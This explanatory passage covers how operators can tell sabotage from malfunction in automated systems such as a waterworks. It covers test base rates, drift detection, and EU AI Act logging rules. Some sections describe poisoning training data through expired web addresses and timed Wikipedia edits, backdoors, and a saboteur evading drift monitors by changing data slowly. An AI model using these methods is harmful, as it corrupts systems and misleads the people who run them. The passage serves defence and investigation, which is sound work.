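When sabotage is rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more innocent errors than cases of sabotage. Suppose that one unexplained error in 100 is sabotage, and that a test detects 90 percent of sabotage but also wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent errors. Of 10,000 unexplained errors, 100 would be sabotage and 9,900 would be innocent. The test would flag 90 cases of sabotage and 495 innocent errors, so only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged errors would be sabotage.

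If the operator gives all 585 a second, independent test that is just as accurate, it will flag 81 of the 90 cases of sabotage and about 25 of the 495 innocent ones. For a case that the second test flags, the probability of sabotage rises to 81 in 106, or about 77 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how common sabotage was to begin with:

| Share of errors that are sabotage | After one positive test | After two |
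|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |

These starting shares are invented. A waterworks could estimate its own from past incidents whose causes are known. Famous cases are a poor guide, because sewage network failures caused by bad software rarely get much attention. The estimate should also change with circumstances. For example, an operator who has just dismissed an angry engineer with a set of keys has reason to start with a higher share for sabotage.

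The second test adds this much only if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. Suppose one test looks for unexpected messages and the other for unexpected settings. A technician repairing the system will cause both, as the staff at Maroochy did. If half of the innocent errors that trigger the first test also trigger the second, about 248 of the 495 will test positive both times, and the probability of sabotage after two positive results is only 25 percent.

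The 90 percent figure is also uncertain, because it can come only from sabotage that somebody has already identified or staged. A saboteur who knows how a test works can choose false data that passes it, as Liu and colleagues showed for power grids. The true figure for such a saboteur may be close to zero, in which case a negative result would be almost no evidence against sabotage.

### Watching for changes in the input

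Software can alert an operator before an error appears by comparing recent inputs with older ones and checking whether they differ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the difference by finding the share of readings in each set that lies at or below each level, then taking the largest gap between the two shares.

Suppose the waterworks has kept 200 cloudiness readings from a period when the laboratory was checking the sensor, and compares them with the latest 200. Each set contains four readings a day for fifty days:

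| Cloudiness | Older readings at or below this level | Recent readings at or below it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 22.5% | 12 points |
| 9 | 26.5% | 45% | 18.5 points |
| 10 | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| 11 | 73.5% | 87% | 13.5 points |
| 12 | 89.5% | 96% | 6.5 points |

The largest difference is at least 19 points. For two sets of n and m readings, the usual threshold is

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)),

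which comes to 0.136 here, or 13.6 points. If nothing had changed, a larger difference would appear only about one time in twenty. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the recent readings are lower.

The calculation is valid only if the readings are independent. Readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so 200 of them contain far less information than 200 independent readings would, and the alarm will sound too often. An operator with 40 sensors should also expect about two false alarms each time they test them all.

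The test cannot show why the readings fell. Less mud may have washed into the reservoir during a dry season, the sensor may be wearing out, or somebody may be subtracting 0.8 from every reading. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images can differ from the ones its model was trained on. Engineers call such a change in the inputs *data drift*.

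The same paper describes feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. These loops can hide a falsification. Suppose the waterworks system also adjusts the dose to keep the reading from a second sensor, on the treated water, at 0.3. If somebody makes that sensor read 0.1 too low, the system will recommend less chemical until the true cloudiness is 0.4 and the sensor reads 0.3 again. That reading looks normal, so the operator needs to monitor the dose too.

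The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be the work of someone trying to compromise the model. This is a reasonable first guess, but abrupt changes can also happen without an attack. The agencies' own examples of drift include a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, which would raise every distance figure by 61 percent at once. The failed chip at NORAD also changed its numbers abruptly.

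The rule is more dangerous in the other direction, because a saboteur can imitate drift by changing the data slowly. If somebody lowers the cloudiness readings by a further 0.004 units each day, each fifty-day set will average 0.2 below the one before. That typically opens a gap of only about five points, so a test that compares each set with the previous one will usually miss it. After two years, the sensor will read 2.9 units too low on water with a cloudiness of 10.

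If the operator always compares new readings with the original 200, the gap should reach about 19 points after roughly 200 days. But a reservoir that was really becoming clearer at the same rate would produce the same gap, so no analysis of those readings alone can distinguish sabotage from a real change. Monthly laboratory tests of the water could distinguish them, as long as the saboteur does not collect the samples.

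The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing regularly. If the recent data are false, retraining fits the model to the false data. An operator should therefore check a sample of the data against an independent source before retraining, even when the change looks natural.

### What official guidance recommends

The agencies' advice on training data covers two cheap ways to plant false documents. One is to buy expired web addresses. Some public datasets are lists of addresses, and anyone who buys one that has expired can change what later users of the list download. The agencies say that buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. They recommend that whoever compiles the list store a hash of each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed.

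Comparing a file's hash with the original works for a photograph that should never change, but it works poorly for a news page that its publisher corrects twice a day, because a legitimate correction also changes the hash. Pages that a crawler collects directly have no original hash to compare.

The other method is to add false text to Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the snapshot captures the text before a volunteer removes it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking the snapshots in a random order or freezing edits long enough for review. An investigator could also compare the times of false edits with the snapshot times, since ordinary vandals have no reason to prefer the hour before a snapshot.

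Later research makes some of the guidance look less reliable. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them, but Souly and colleagues found that doubling the clean text barely changed how many planted documents a backdoor needed. The agencies also suggest trusting a picture's caption only if it appears on many websites, which makes poisoning more expensive but would not stop someone with 150 websites.

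In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), which classifies attacks on machine learning by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that make predictions, the capabilities include control of the training data, the model, the inputs or the source code, and the ability to send the model queries.

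An investigator can turn this into a list of people by asking who had each kind of access. If the inputs were false but the training data and software were intact, the list may shrink to those who could reach the sensor and its connections. Vassilev and colleagues write that, for predictive systems, a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, so the investigator might look for someone who could have arranged both. However, an innocent user may also set off a backdoor if its trigger is an ordinary word.

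The classification does not help an operator with the earlier question of whether there was an attack, because it leaves out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker. NIST's guidance is also voluntary.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. AAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains how engineers can use these records to find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour, detect drift and identify the data that went into a model.

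Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises it as requiring resilience to errors and faults, and protection against attacks such as data poisoning. The text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The general duty to resist interference refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not obviously include a company's own employees.

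Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets two dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 12 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

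Systems already in use on those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private waterworks that installed a system in November 2027 and didn't change its design would never have to comply with either article.

The law is also vague about what the records must contain. Article 12 gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, who verified the result and, if the search found a match, the input. An investigator could therefore examine the picture behind a false match, but might have no picture to examine if the system failed to recognise somebody, because the list doesn't require keeping one.

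According to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The slow falsification at the waterworks would take about 200 days to become noticeable, and by then the operator could lawfully have deleted the records of how it began.

Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order some operators to keep data for longer if it needs that data to check compliance. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same developer or another company in its group, which probably includes Grok. Such an order could have helped settle the disputes about Grok's instructions, but only if xAI still had the records when the order arrived.

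### Which mistake costs more

Sabotage may get worse while an operator replaces sound parts, as it did at Maroochy, because a saboteur can learn from what the engineers do and adapt to their repairs, whereas a worn part can only deteriorate.

If the cause is a defect, an operator who looks for saboteurs leaves it in place, and every user remains exposed to it. The search can also harm innocent people. Staff who have seen a colleague accused after reporting an error may not report the next one. Roy and Dey, who tried to separate faults from attacks by their physical effects, warn that misclassifying either can lead to the wrong remedy and severe disruption.

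The operator can roughly compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that ignoring a real saboteur would cost the waterworks $900,000, and that searching for one who does not exist would cost $100,000, including the damage the defect does in the meantime. After one positive test, the chance of sabotage is about 15 percent, so the expected cost of ignoring the possibility is about $138,000 and the expected cost of a needless search is about $85,000. The search is worthwhile even though there is probably no saboteur. With these costs, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of sabotage is above 10 percent.

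Engineers can often check for sabotage and malfunction at the same time. They can record all the messages while replacing parts one at a time, so that they know which replacement helped. This is slower than reinstalling everything at once, but if a complete reinstallation fixes the system, they still won't know what caused the errors.

Different responses also need different amounts of evidence. The waterworks can change its locks and passwords when the probability of sabotage is 15 percent, because this does little harm if there was no saboteur. Even at 77 percent, it should not dismiss the operator with the eight bad mornings. There is still nearly one chance in four that nobody sabotaged anything, and proof of sabotage would not show that he did it.
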